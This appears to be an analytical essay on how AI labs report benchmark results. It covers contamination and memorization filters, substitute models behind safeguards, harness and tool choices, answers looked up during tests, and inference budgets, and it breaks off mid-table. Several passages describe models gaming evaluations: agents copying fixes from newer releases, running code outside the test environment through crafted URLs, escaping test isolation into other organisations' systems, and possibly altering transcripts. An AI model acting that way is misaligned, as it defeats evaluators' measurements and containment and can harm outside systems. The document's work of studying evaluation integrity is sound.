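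The examples are not equally convincing. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when `username` is `None`, and it returned the exact repair, which also checks whether `password` is `None`. The hint didn't mention passwords, so this is good evidence of recall. Gemini 3 Flash needed only an identifier in the username task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library, but the repair deleted those lines. Any system taking the test receives the old code anyway, so the example shows that Claude memorized code from Astropy, but it is weaker evidence that Claude memorized the fix.

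OpenAI did not report how many tasks showed strong contamination in each model. Its examples establish that all three models had seen some of the material, but a reader can't tell whether ten tasks were affected or three hundred.

The audit also implies a rough ceiling of 83.6% on honest scores, if the 82 flawed tasks were truly impossible. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. It must have passed more than 50 of the 82 on average, even if it passed every other task. One explanation is that it had memorized solutions. Another is that a stronger model can study the surrounding code and guess what its programmers would have done. OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable. Anthropic's own checks on Mythos Preview are direct evidence about which explanation is right.

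### Rewritten questions and closed-book answers

In its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic dealt with contamination differently for different benchmarks.

Anthropic rewrote 100 questions by hand from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. It changed the answer to each question while keeping the difficulty about the same, for example by asking for a different label on the chart, or for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. A model that relied on remembered answers should do worse on the new versions. Mythos Preview did better on them, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to the score.

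That is reassuring about memorized answers, but not conclusive. Three models from three labs all improved, so the rewritten questions may be slightly easier, and that could hide a small drop in scores from the loss of memorized answers. The sample is also small, and at a score near 86%, chance in the choice of questions can move a 100-question result by about seven points either way. Finally, most of the rewritten questions concern the same charts, so a model that has memorized a chart from its original paper can answer the old and new questions equally well.

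For BrowseComp, the web-search test, Anthropic could not tell which answers had leaked, so it ran Mythos Preview with no web access and no reasoning stage before the answer. The model got 24.0% right, although questions that normally take a long search should be very hard under those conditions unless the model already has the answer.

The model reached some of the correct answers only after working through possibilities from its general knowledge in long replies, which is closer to deduction than to recall. Among replies of 5,000 tokens or fewer, 15.1% were correct, and Anthropic considers this a better upper limit on memorization.

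The headline BrowseComp score was 86.9%. If the model knew 15.1% of the answers from memory and got all of those right in the full test, its success rate on the remaining questions would be 84.6%, only 2.3 points lower. If it knew 24.0%, the rate would be 82.8%. Corrections of this size would be about as large as the improvement Anthropic reported over Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 83.7%, although Opus 4.6 may also have remembered some answers.

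The closed-book result is not quite an upper limit, because the run would miss cases where a model remembers too little to produce the answer unaided but enough to guide its search. Still, the test gives readers a number instead of only a warning, and any lab could run it on any search benchmark at little cost.

### Scoring again without the suspect tasks

Anthropic used a memorization filter on three SWE-bench tests (Verified, Pro and Multilingual). The filter flags tasks whose solutions a model may have recalled, so that the lab can score the model again without them.

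An auditor built on Claude compared every patch with the original repair and estimated the probability that the model had memorized that repair. Signs of memorization included reproducing a distinctive comment and copying code word for word when other solutions were available. Anthropic told the auditor to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule-based check looked for long stretches of identical comments. If either method flagged any attempt by any of the compared models, the task counted as suspect for all of them.

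A lab could choose a cut-off that suits its new model. Anthropic avoided this by trying every cut-off and plotting the scores at each. At 0.7, its reference setting, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The unfiltered leads were 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual, so a substantial lead remained on all three. The curves became erratic only when fewer than about 30 tasks were left.

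This is an unusually open way to report a filter, but one of Anthropic's arguments for the filter seems wrong. Anthropic calls the rule conservative against Mythos Preview because it also removes tasks that only the older models may have memorized. But removing a task that an older model passed from memory lowers that model's count of successes. The removal can also lower Mythos Preview's own score, but it can't shrink its lead, which is what Anthropic set out to defend. A count of the flags each model triggered would have let readers separate the two effects.

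An invented example shows what readers can and can't learn from filtered scores. Two models attempt 500 tasks, and a filter flags 60 of them.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 flagged tasks | 55 solved (91.7%) | 30 solved (50.0%) | 41.7 points |
| 440 other tasks | 352 solved (80.0%) | 330 solved (75.0%) | 5.0 points |
| All 500 tasks | 407 solved (81.4%) | 360 solved (72.0%) | 9.4 points |

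Removing the flagged tasks cuts A's lead from 9.4 points to 5.0. This doesn't prove that memorization accounted for the other 4.4 points or that 5.0 is the true lead.

But the two figures come from tests of different difficulty. Model B solved 75% of the ordinary tasks and only half of the flagged ones, so the flagged tasks were harder, at least for B. Removing them raised B's score by three points without any improvement in the model. Model A may have passed the flagged tasks from memory, or it may be better at programming, with its largest advantage on hard problems. If memory contributed nothing, A's lead on the full benchmark is 9.4 points. If A would have solved 30 of the flagged tasks without memory, as B did, its lead would be 4.4 points. If it would have solved none of them, B would lead by 1.6 points.

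Anthropic's curves are ambiguous in the same way. As Anthropic relaxed the filter and returned flagged tasks to the test, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some hard tasks that the older models couldn't solve. It is also consistent with Mythos Preview simply being better at hard tasks.

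These filters can also lower the score of a model that has memorized nothing. A patch that closely resembles the original repair will usually pass the tests, so wrongly flagged tasks tend to be successes. If such a model solves 400 of 500 tasks and the auditor wrongly flags and excludes 20 of those successes, its score drops from 80.0% to 79.2%.

For these reasons, a filtered score shouldn't replace the original. A lab needs to publish both scores, the flagging rule and the number of flagged tasks. In the invented example, the lab could write: "Our auditor flagged 60 of 500 tasks, on which at least one attempt by either model had a memorization probability above 0.7. Model A scored 81.4% on all tasks and 80.0% on the 440 unflagged tasks, and model B scored 72.0% and 75.0%." It would be better to list the flagged tasks too, so that outsiders could repeat the calculation for other models.

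Launch announcements often disclose much less than this. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score and a footnote in the Claude Opus 4.7 announcement, both acknowledging possible memorization. Ganhotra argues that a leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. Readers can't tell from an asterisk alone how much to doubt the score.

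A contamination check on one model can't be carried over to the next, which may have memorized more or less. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5. For memorization screening, it referred readers to the Mythos Preview card, which explains the method but gives results for an older model. Anthropic had already built the filter, so it could easily have repeated the screening on the new models.

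Labs also exclude tasks for reasons other than memorization, and they should disclose those exclusions in the same way. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, but even the original program sometimes fails the tests. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had left out the 34 of 200 tasks on which the original program scored below 0.9, and that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.6% on the other 166. This rule depends only on the original program, so no model's answers can influence which tasks stay in. Anthropic disclosed both the rule and the number of excluded tasks, and only the score on all 200 is missing.

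### Dropping the benchmark

Sometimes none of these repairs works. Anthropic rewrote part of CharXiv but had no good way to do the same for MMMU-Pro, the benchmark with textbook images in the training data. It could easily write equally difficult variants only for the small number of questions about charts and figures, and testing those alone would have given a biased picture. Anthropic therefore left the benchmark out and explained why.

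The explanation makes that decision reasonable. Without it, a reader might have suspected a disappointing score. But two months earlier, Anthropic had reported 73.9% on MMMU-Pro for Claude Opus 4.6, without tools. The textbooks and homework sites that supplied the images already existed then, so the same problem may have affected that score. A lab that drops a benchmark because of its training data should also state whether the problem affects the scores it has already published.

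OpenAI urged other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic kept reporting it through June, citing its filter as a defense. In September, Anthropic no longer listed the benchmark and gave no reason in its section on the SWE-bench tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree partly because they wanted the score for different purposes. Anthropic wanted to show that one Claude model was better than another, and a large lead that survives filtering is decent evidence of that. OpenAI wanted to know whether a higher percentage still meant better real-world programming. A filter for memorized patches can't help much with that question, because it leaves in place the tests that reject correct work. OpenAI has the better case there, and a score of 95.5% is hard to interpret when at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are seriously flawed.

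A new benchmark can also be contaminated. OpenAI's probing found contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, although the cases were rarer and milder and no model produced a complete repair word for word. The lower contamination supported OpenAI's recommendation to use Pro, which it later withdrew.

### A lab's own detector

Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain Mythos Preview's gains on SWE-bench. A skeptic may object that Anthropic used a detector built on Claude, and that a lab's own model can't be relied on to rule out memorization in related models.

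The auditor had to ignore any similarity that a competent programmer would produce, so it had to judge which solutions come naturally to programmers. If its own training data included the original repair, it might well judge that repair natural. The more thoroughly a family of models has learned a solution, the less likely an auditor from the same family may be to flag it as suspicious.

Trying every cut-off doesn't resolve this, because a memorized patch that the auditor rates at zero is never excluded. The rule-based check helps because it involves no judgment about what is natural, but it only catches copied comments. Anthropic also cites similar gains on internal benchmarks that were in no training corpus, which is the right sort of evidence, but outsiders can't examine it.

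The size of the lead is a better defense. With the filter at 0.7, Mythos Preview still led Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified by at least 9.6 points, or roughly 40 tasks. For memorization to explain that whole lead, the auditor would have to have missed about 40 memorized tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, after catching between 40 and 75. That would take a poor detector, but not an implausibly poor one. On SWE-bench Pro, it would have to have missed about 130 such tasks after catching at most 110, which is much harder to believe. The objection somewhat weakens Anthropic's unqualified conclusion, but it doesn't make it plausible that memorization explains the whole improvement.

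A lab's detector is also more believable when it finds something than when it finds nothing, because the lab wants a clean result and a weak test would produce one too. OpenAI used GPT-5 to examine GPT-5.2 and published evidence against its own model, a result it had little reason to invent. Anthropic acknowledged a broader version of this problem in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, having used the model extensively to debug the software that evaluated it. The company did not think this posed a significant risk for that model, but it warned that people under time pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

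Outsiders can also check for contamination. The security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 programming tasks and confirmed cheating on 38 of them (19%), almost all of it recall of published fixes from the training data. By comparison, Anthropic's filter removed 8–15% for Mythos Preview. The two figures don't conflict, because the models, tasks and definitions all differ. Still, memorized fixes seem common enough to justify an outside check.

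A lab could have another company's model audit the same patches. It could also measure how often its own auditor misses real cases by training a small model on known repairs and counting how many of the copied patches the auditor catches. Neither step requires the lab to reveal anything about its training data.

An easier check for Mythos Preview would compare two lists of tasks. OpenAI's engineers identified 82 flawed tasks that a model should rarely pass without inside knowledge, and Anthropic's auditor identified the tasks whose patches looked memorized. If Mythos Preview passed the flawed tasks from memory, the two lists should overlap heavily. But Anthropic's card doesn't list the flagged tasks, and Ganhotra complains that OpenAI abandoned the benchmark without publishing an audit trail, so nobody outside the two companies can make the comparison.

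## How to describe the tested system, its tools and its web access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard meant to keep the model from speeding up other companies' AI development. At launch, it altered the model's capabilities while the model ran. According to the system card's changelog, Anthropic had replaced this safeguard by June 11 with one that sends requests for such work to an older model. Someone who tested Fable 5 on machine-learning tasks on June 10 and again on June 12 may have tested two different systems with the same name.

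A contamination check covers what a model learned before the test. Readers also need to know exactly which system the lab tested, and the model's name often isn't enough to identify it.

### What identifies the tested system

In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks for the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. That list leaves out substitute models and changes to the benchmark, which can matter just as much. A lab should report:

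- The exact version of the model. Labs save snapshots of a model during training, and one snapshot can score differently from another. Anthropic noted in June that its ProgramBench figures for Claude Opus 4.8 came from a near-final snapshot. If a lab submits a special variant to a leaderboard, that variant needs its own label.
- The reasoning effort. More isn't always better. The programming benchmark FrontierCode fails any patch that touches files outside the task. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 did best on it at medium effort, because at higher settings the model made more small edits that nobody had requested.
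- The active safeguards and the date of the run, since labs adjust safeguards after release.
- Any substitute model that answered requests the safeguards stopped.
- The harness and its settings.
- The tools the model could use, such as web search, code execution or image cropping.
- Any change to the official benchmark, including a new judge or scoring formula.

Changing how a benchmark is run and scored can shift a result more than a new model would. GDP.pdf, from Surge AI, has 100 questions about dense professional documents. Anthropic's June card gave Surge's result for Fable 5, which was 29.8% without tools. In September Anthropic reported 82.7% for the same model, also without tools. Surge passed an answer only if it met every criterion, while Anthropic averaged the share of criteria met and also used its own harness and a different judge model. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria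 scores 0% under Surge's rule and 90% under Anthropic's. Anthropic disclosed these changes, but someone who saw only the two numbers would think that Fable 5 had improved greatly.

Giving a modified benchmark a new name reduces the risk that readers will confuse its scores with scores on the original. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, and published its scores under the name CritPT-Corrected.

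### When a different model answers

Fable 5 came with classifiers, programs that screen requests for sensitive topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's apps automatically sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The API refused them by default, though developers could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards.

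Anthropic reported scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. It also disclosed that Opus 4.8 had taken over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If Anthropic had counted those trials as failures, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, which is lower than Opus 4.8's score.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from outside testers, who faced the same choice and handled it differently. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, accepted the substitute's answers on about 8% of tasks and ranked Fable 5 first. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

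The choice hardly affected Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index, which was 75.14% with the substitute, Opus 4.8, and 74.92% without it. The effect was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with the substitute, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th without it. The difference is about 75 questions, so Opus 4.8 supplied roughly two in five of the correct answers in the higher score.

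The lower figure mostly reflects how often the classifiers intervened, and the higher one is a joint result for two models, so neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows. The 94.1% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 is better evidence of what the underlying model can do, but outsiders couldn't check it because they had no access to that model.

The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. It passed 22.8% of these, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the full test, with Opus 4.8's help, it passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 either way, by one point or by two. (The published figures don't quite fit together. The evaluators put the share of refused tasks at about 35% and the pass rate on diverted tasks at 17.6%, which would give 21.0% overall. A count of the tasks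 in each group would clear this up.)

*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* objects that the public can't use the version scored without safeguards, and that the version with safeguards keeps changing. Both points are fair, and the remedy is to publish more numbers and date them. A lab can give the score with the substitute, the share of tasks the substitute worked on, and other models' scores on the tasks that the tested model did alone.

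The share of tasks in which a second model stepped in can be misleading. When Anthropic used Fable 5.1 to compare single agents and teams of agents on ProgramBench, Opus 5 stepped in at least once in 72% of runs but completed fewer than 1% of the turns. A reader who saw only the 72% figure might wrongly credit Opus 5 with most of the score.

The rule for blocked requests can also vary within one system card. In September, Fable 5.1 scored zero wherever its safeguards intervened on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. On other benchmarks, Opus 4.8 completed the blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the blocked biology tasks. In June, Anthropic gave no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because its classifiers blocked that kind of task, but in September it reported a score of 86.3% without explaining beside it what had changed.

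Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a later release, uses a simpler format that other labs could copy. It lists scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks. It attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened, so readers can see that the safeguards lowered the score by 0.7 points.

### One model in three harnesses

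A lab often changes its model and its harness at the same time, so readers can't separate the two effects. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that compares AI agents, includes a case where the model stayed the same. The benchmark was CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers.

The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists that model's score as 33.33% (15 of 45 tasks) in a general-purpose harness and 42.22% (19 tasks) in another harness, CORE-Agent. Its page on Anthropic's coding tool, *Claude Code*, lists 77.78% (35 tasks) for the same model. The best result was also the cheapest, at $87, compared with $127 for the general-purpose harness and $169 for CORE-Agent.

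The leaderboard's team published the CORE-Agent result a week before the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them about the better one. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that they spent three days validating it. According to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the lead over CORE-Agent grew when they fixed a few grading errors by hand, and they declared the benchmark solved. A reader of the original result would have concluded that Opus 4.5 failed at most of the benchmark's tasks.

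When both models ran in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35.6 points higher than the older Claude Opus 4.1. But Opus 4.5 scored 42.22% in CORE-Agent, the same as Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, so someone who compared those two results would find no progress between the models.

Changing the harness can also affect a score less than noise does. Anthropic measured GPT-5.5 at 83% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent, and cites 83.4% for the same model in OpenAI's Codex. The benchmark's maintainers also ran GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent and got 81%, so repeating the test in the same harness changed the score by 2 points, compared with 0.4 points for changing the harness.

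A harness is most likely to matter when a task is long and the harness lacks something the model needs. OpenAI gives the example of compaction, in which the harness condenses the earlier part of a session so the model can keep working. GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks with compaction than without it. A lab that tested GPT-5.5 without compaction and reported only the model's name would understate what the model can do.

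Labs sometimes have good reasons to switch harnesses. Anthropic stopped using the Terminus-2 harness in June after finding that it timed out 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent at one effort setting. But scores from a new harness can't be compared with older scores unless the lab reruns the older models on it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reran older models when it changed its testing software and expanded its tasks.

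### How much tools add

Tools are the part of the harness that labs disclose best, because they often publish scores with and without them. Anthropic's cards contain several such pairs:

| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
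| Chartography (specialized charts) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD (3D parts, scored from 0 to 1) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, web search, page fetching and code execution raised Mythos Preview's score by 7.9 points, or nearly 200 of the 2,500 questions. On Chartography, the model's score doubled when it could crop the image and analyze it with code. BenchCAD asks for code that reproduces a part shown in pictures, and tools let the model check its work by looking at what its code produces. On GDP.pdf, tools made no real difference to Fable 5.1's score.

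Tools can change how models rank as well as what they score. In the figures that Anthropic collected in April for Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without tools and GPT-5.4 scored 39.8%. With tools, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, at 52.1% to 51.4%. On BenchCAD, Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored almost the same without tools (0.376 and 0.366), but Opus 5 scored much higher with them (0.821, against 0.675 for Fable 5).

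Comparing scores obtained with tools to scores obtained without them can produce a misleading ranking. On the Mythos 5.2 page, Anthropic lists Chartography scores without tools of 73.4% for Fable 5.2, 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra. If someone compared these with Fable 5.1's 86.2%, which was obtained with tools, the oldest of the four models would appear to be the best. The same page lists Fable 5.1 at 44.8% without tools, up from 42.6% in the September card, so even a model's name and its tools aren't enough to identify a result.

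"With tools" can mean different tools and different token limits. Before April, Anthropic gave its models only a cropping tool on image benchmarks. For Mythos Preview, it added a full programming environment and reran the older models with the same tools, which kept the comparison fair. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens and Fable 5.1 only 1 million, which may partly explain why Fable 5.1 gained less.

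The score without tools is better evidence of what a model knows and can reason out, while the score with tools is better evidence of how it would do as a research assistant. But a model with web access may also find the exam's answers online.

### Answers found during the test

Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination, the fifth type in their scheme. Sometimes the answer is already in the test environment. If an evaluator running the Django username task leaves the project's later history in the copy of the code, the model can look up the fix with a single command, without web access or any memory of Django. Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that models score lower when evaluators restrict access to later changes.

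A model can sometimes get the answer from the web without using a search engine. Programming agents often have to download software packages, and the newest release of a package may contain the fix that the task asks for. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that agents consistently copied fixes from newer releases on Senior SWE-bench, a test of advanced programming, and that five tasks no longer count toward the score.

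Snorkel AI calls this reward hacking. Angulo and colleagues would call it acquired contamination, because they distinguish between a model learning something about the answer and manipulating the grader. The two problems need different remedies. A better grader wouldn't have caught the copied fixes, because they were correct.

Using a new benchmark doesn't prevent contamination, because a model with web access can find answers posted after its training cutoff. The benchmark's creators can't certify that their test is free of this problem, since they don't control whether an evaluator allows web access or whether a model searches for the answers. The same benchmark can produce a clean score when one lab runs it offline and a contaminated score when another runs it with search. Angulo and colleagues conclude that the disclosure must accompany each score.

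Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions, after a better detection system flagged answers the model had reached by an unintended route. In the single-agent set-up, the system found three more such cases. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent set-up, the system flagged 11 cases. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. The model got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

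These corrections are too small to change anyone's view of Opus 4.6. But they cover only the cases Anthropic detected, and the effect varies between models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found nine more cases in the single-agent runs, and the score fell by 0.71 points, about three times as much as for Opus 4.6.

### Controls, and what each leaves open

The simplest control is a list of blocked sites. Anthropic published the list of more than 70 entries that it used when testing Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam. It includes Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI datasets, and what appear to be seven mirrors of it. It also includes seven addresses of one web archive, several homework sites, a translation service that can display other pages, two individual social media posts and a page on a shopping site. Publishing the list helps other evaluators reproduce the test conditions. But such a list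 can only cover leaks that someone has already found, and some of the entries are odd enough to suggest that new leaks are hard to predict.

Anthropic also restricted the tool that fetches web pages to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results. In internal tests without this restriction, Anthropic had found that a model could write web addresses that made public web services run its code outside the test environment. The restriction prevents this, but a model can still follow an ordinary search result to a page with the answers.

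Cutting off all network access is the main control against finding answers on the web, according to Angulo and colleagues. It is unsuitable for a benchmark that tests web search, and it does not remove answers already inside the test environment. Access to software packages can be enough to spoil a test, as the copied fixes on Senior SWE-bench show, yet evaluators may be tempted to make such exceptions. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when models under test broke out of their test environment and into other organizations' systems. A lab should therefore report whether it isolated the test environment and whether it monitored the boundary.

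Some evaluators may only tell the model not to look up answers. Angulo and colleagues don't accept this as a control, because it relies on the tested system following the instruction. The instruction may well reduce lookups, but it can't show that there were none.

Someone also has to review the transcripts, the records of what the model did. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 review every transcript from the runs with tools and flag any in which Fable 5.1 seemed to have taken an answer from a source about the exam. Such a review can catch leaks that the blocklist missed, but it can also miss some. After Opus 4.6's launch, Anthropic found three cases on this exam that its original review had overlooked, and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. A model that escapes its environment may also be able to alter the transcript, which is another reason to monitor that environment's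 boundary separately.

A lab that reviews transcripts should publish how many it flagged and how many cases it confirmed. Anthropic describes its review in its September account of the exam but gives neither number, so readers can't tell how many answers it removed from Fable 5.1's score.

Finally, the lab must decide how to score answers it confirms the model looked up. Anthropic marks them wrong on Humanity's Last Exam, which is simple and removes any benefit from looking up an answer, but can understate the model's ability. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of Opus 4.6's flagged multi-agent answers on BrowseComp wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.87 points instead of 0.24, even though the model answered eight of those questions correctly on a second run without the leaks. Sonnet 4.6 answered only five of 11 correctly on the same kind of run, so a lab can't assume that a model would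 have answered correctly without the leaks.

Running the questions again is fairer if the lab does it only once, not until the model succeeds. Removing the tasks for every model, as on Senior SWE-bench, keeps the comparison even but changes the test. Any of these rules is defensible if the lab says which one it used and how many questions were affected. For Opus 4.6, this sentence would have been enough: "We flagged 11 of 1,266 answers as retrieved from leaked sources, blocked those sources and ran the 11 questions once more, and the model answered eight correctly."

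## How to report the inference budget

Besides describing its model, harness and tools, a lab has to report how much work it let the system do on each task. A percentage score doesn't show whether the system had ten minutes or ten hours, or whether it answered once or a hundred times. These limits can change a score by more than the gap between rival models.

### What counts as budget

OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to report turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost. Some of those words cover several choices, so a lab should spell out:

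- Tokens per task. The limit and the amount used are different facts. Claude Mythos Preview could spend up to 3 million tokens on a BrowseComp question but averaged 226,000. The lab should also say whether its count includes the text the model read, its reasoning and the grader's tokens.
- Reasoning effort. The name of a setting doesn't tell readers how much it costs. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, Claude Fable 5.1 scored about the same at its two highest settings, but the lower one used about 25% fewer output tokens.
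- Attempts. Readers need to know how many tries the system had, whether it learned between tries that it was wrong, and whether the score is the average or the best.
- Parallel samples, which are several answers that a system writes side by side and then combines. They can be part of the product itself. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses parallel computation.
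- Wall-clock limits. These penalize slow servers as well as slow thinking, because a model that produces fewer tokens per second gets through fewer steps before time runs out.
- The number of agents. When Anthropic tested teams of agents on ProgramBench, it limited each agent to 1 million tokens, so a team of five could use 5 million. The five-agent team reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed, but at a higher cost.
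- Money, with the prices behind the figure.

Anthropic's April account of its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results shows that an inference budget can be reported briefly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each of 89 tasks and reported the average. It ran the model at maximum effort, with a limit of 1 million tokens per task and the benchmark's official time limits. The main omission is how much of the token and time limits the model actually used.

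### Four scores from ten attempts

Suppose a model attempts one math problem ten times. Three answers are right, and five of the seven wrong answers are the same wrong number. A lab could summarize these ten attempts in four ways:

| Measure | Result here | Can a user get this without the answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1: the chance that one attempt succeeds | 30% | Yes, by asking once |
| pass@5: the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds | 91.7% | Only if the user can recognize a correct answer |
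| Majority vote: the most common of the ten answers | Wrong | Yes, if the answers are short enough to compare |
| Best of ten: the answer that a scorer rates highest | Right or wrong, depending on the scorer | Yes, if the scorer works without the key |

Pass@5 is useful to people who can tell which of the five attempts worked, such as a programmer with a thorough set of tests or an attacker who will know whether a break-in succeeded. It doesn't help a patient who gets five different diagnoses and can't tell which is right. The same distinction applies to best-of-k. If a lab picks the best answer with a separate model, users could do the same. If it picks with the benchmark's hidden tests, the score is pass@k, even if the lab calls it best-of-k.

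The 91.7% comes from a formula in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number of successes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of those choices contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. With k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%.

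There is a tempting shortcut. If each attempt fails 70% of the time, five in a row fail with probability 0.7 to the fifth power, which makes pass@5 83.2%. That would be correct if the model's true success rate were exactly 30%, but ten attempts only give an estimate of the true rate, and the shortcut turns errors in that estimate into a bias. For a model with a true rate of 30%, the formula averages 83.2% over many repetitions of the ten-attempt experiment, while the shortcut averages about 76%. (Any single experiment can still miss, as the 91.7% would in this case.)

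The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and numerous relative to k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using n for the number of tests run on a single program. A program that passes three of its ten tests has failed, but the misapplied formula would give it a pass@5 of 91.7%.

Readers also can't work out pass@k from a headline score. If a model always solves half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 50%. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its pass@1 is still 50% but its pass@5 is 96.9%. Real benchmarks can be close to the first case. Anthropic found that on two-thirds of Terminal-Bench-Science tasks, a given model succeeded either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. A lab therefore has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

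The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. For Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and data tasks, Anthropic published pass@1, pass@3 and the share of tasks that a model solved in all three trials. Claude Opus 4.8 was ahead of Claude Opus 5 on pass@3 (88.0% to 87.0%) but behind on pass@1 (79.9% to 80.6%) and on tasks solved in all three trials (71.3% to 73.1%). These gaps amount to a task or two, so they don't establish which model is better. But a lab that published only one of the three measures could have chosen which model appeared to be ahead.

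Allowing more attempts per problem (a larger k) usually means a larger budget, so a fair comparison has to hold total tokens fixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 41.7% with one attempt to 60.6% with ten, though a user who couldn't tell which of the ten answers was right wouldn't benefit. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

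### How far the budget moves a score

In simulated cyberattacks run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), using ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59%, but OpenAI's playbook doesn't specify whether that gain is relative or in percentage points.

The 59% gain is almost certainly relative rather than in percentage points. AISI's main simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps with up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview completed 22. A gain of 59 percentage points would be about 19 steps, which is more than Opus 4.6 completed in total and would mean Mythos Preview started from only three. A relative gain of 59% that ended at 16 steps would have started from about 10, which is far more plausible.

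AISI found no plateau in that evaluation and expected Mythos Preview to get further with more than 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later found that three of the five models they examined were still improving at the limit, but a newer version of Mythos Preview had leveled off at a high number of steps without completing them all.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the whole attack on less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens could have truthfully reported that no model completed the attack, and someone using that result to decide whether a model is dangerous would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

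Budgets matter much less on some other benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models in one harness, with budgets well above the usual ones and repeated chances to submit an answer:

| Benchmark | Top of the usual budget range (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
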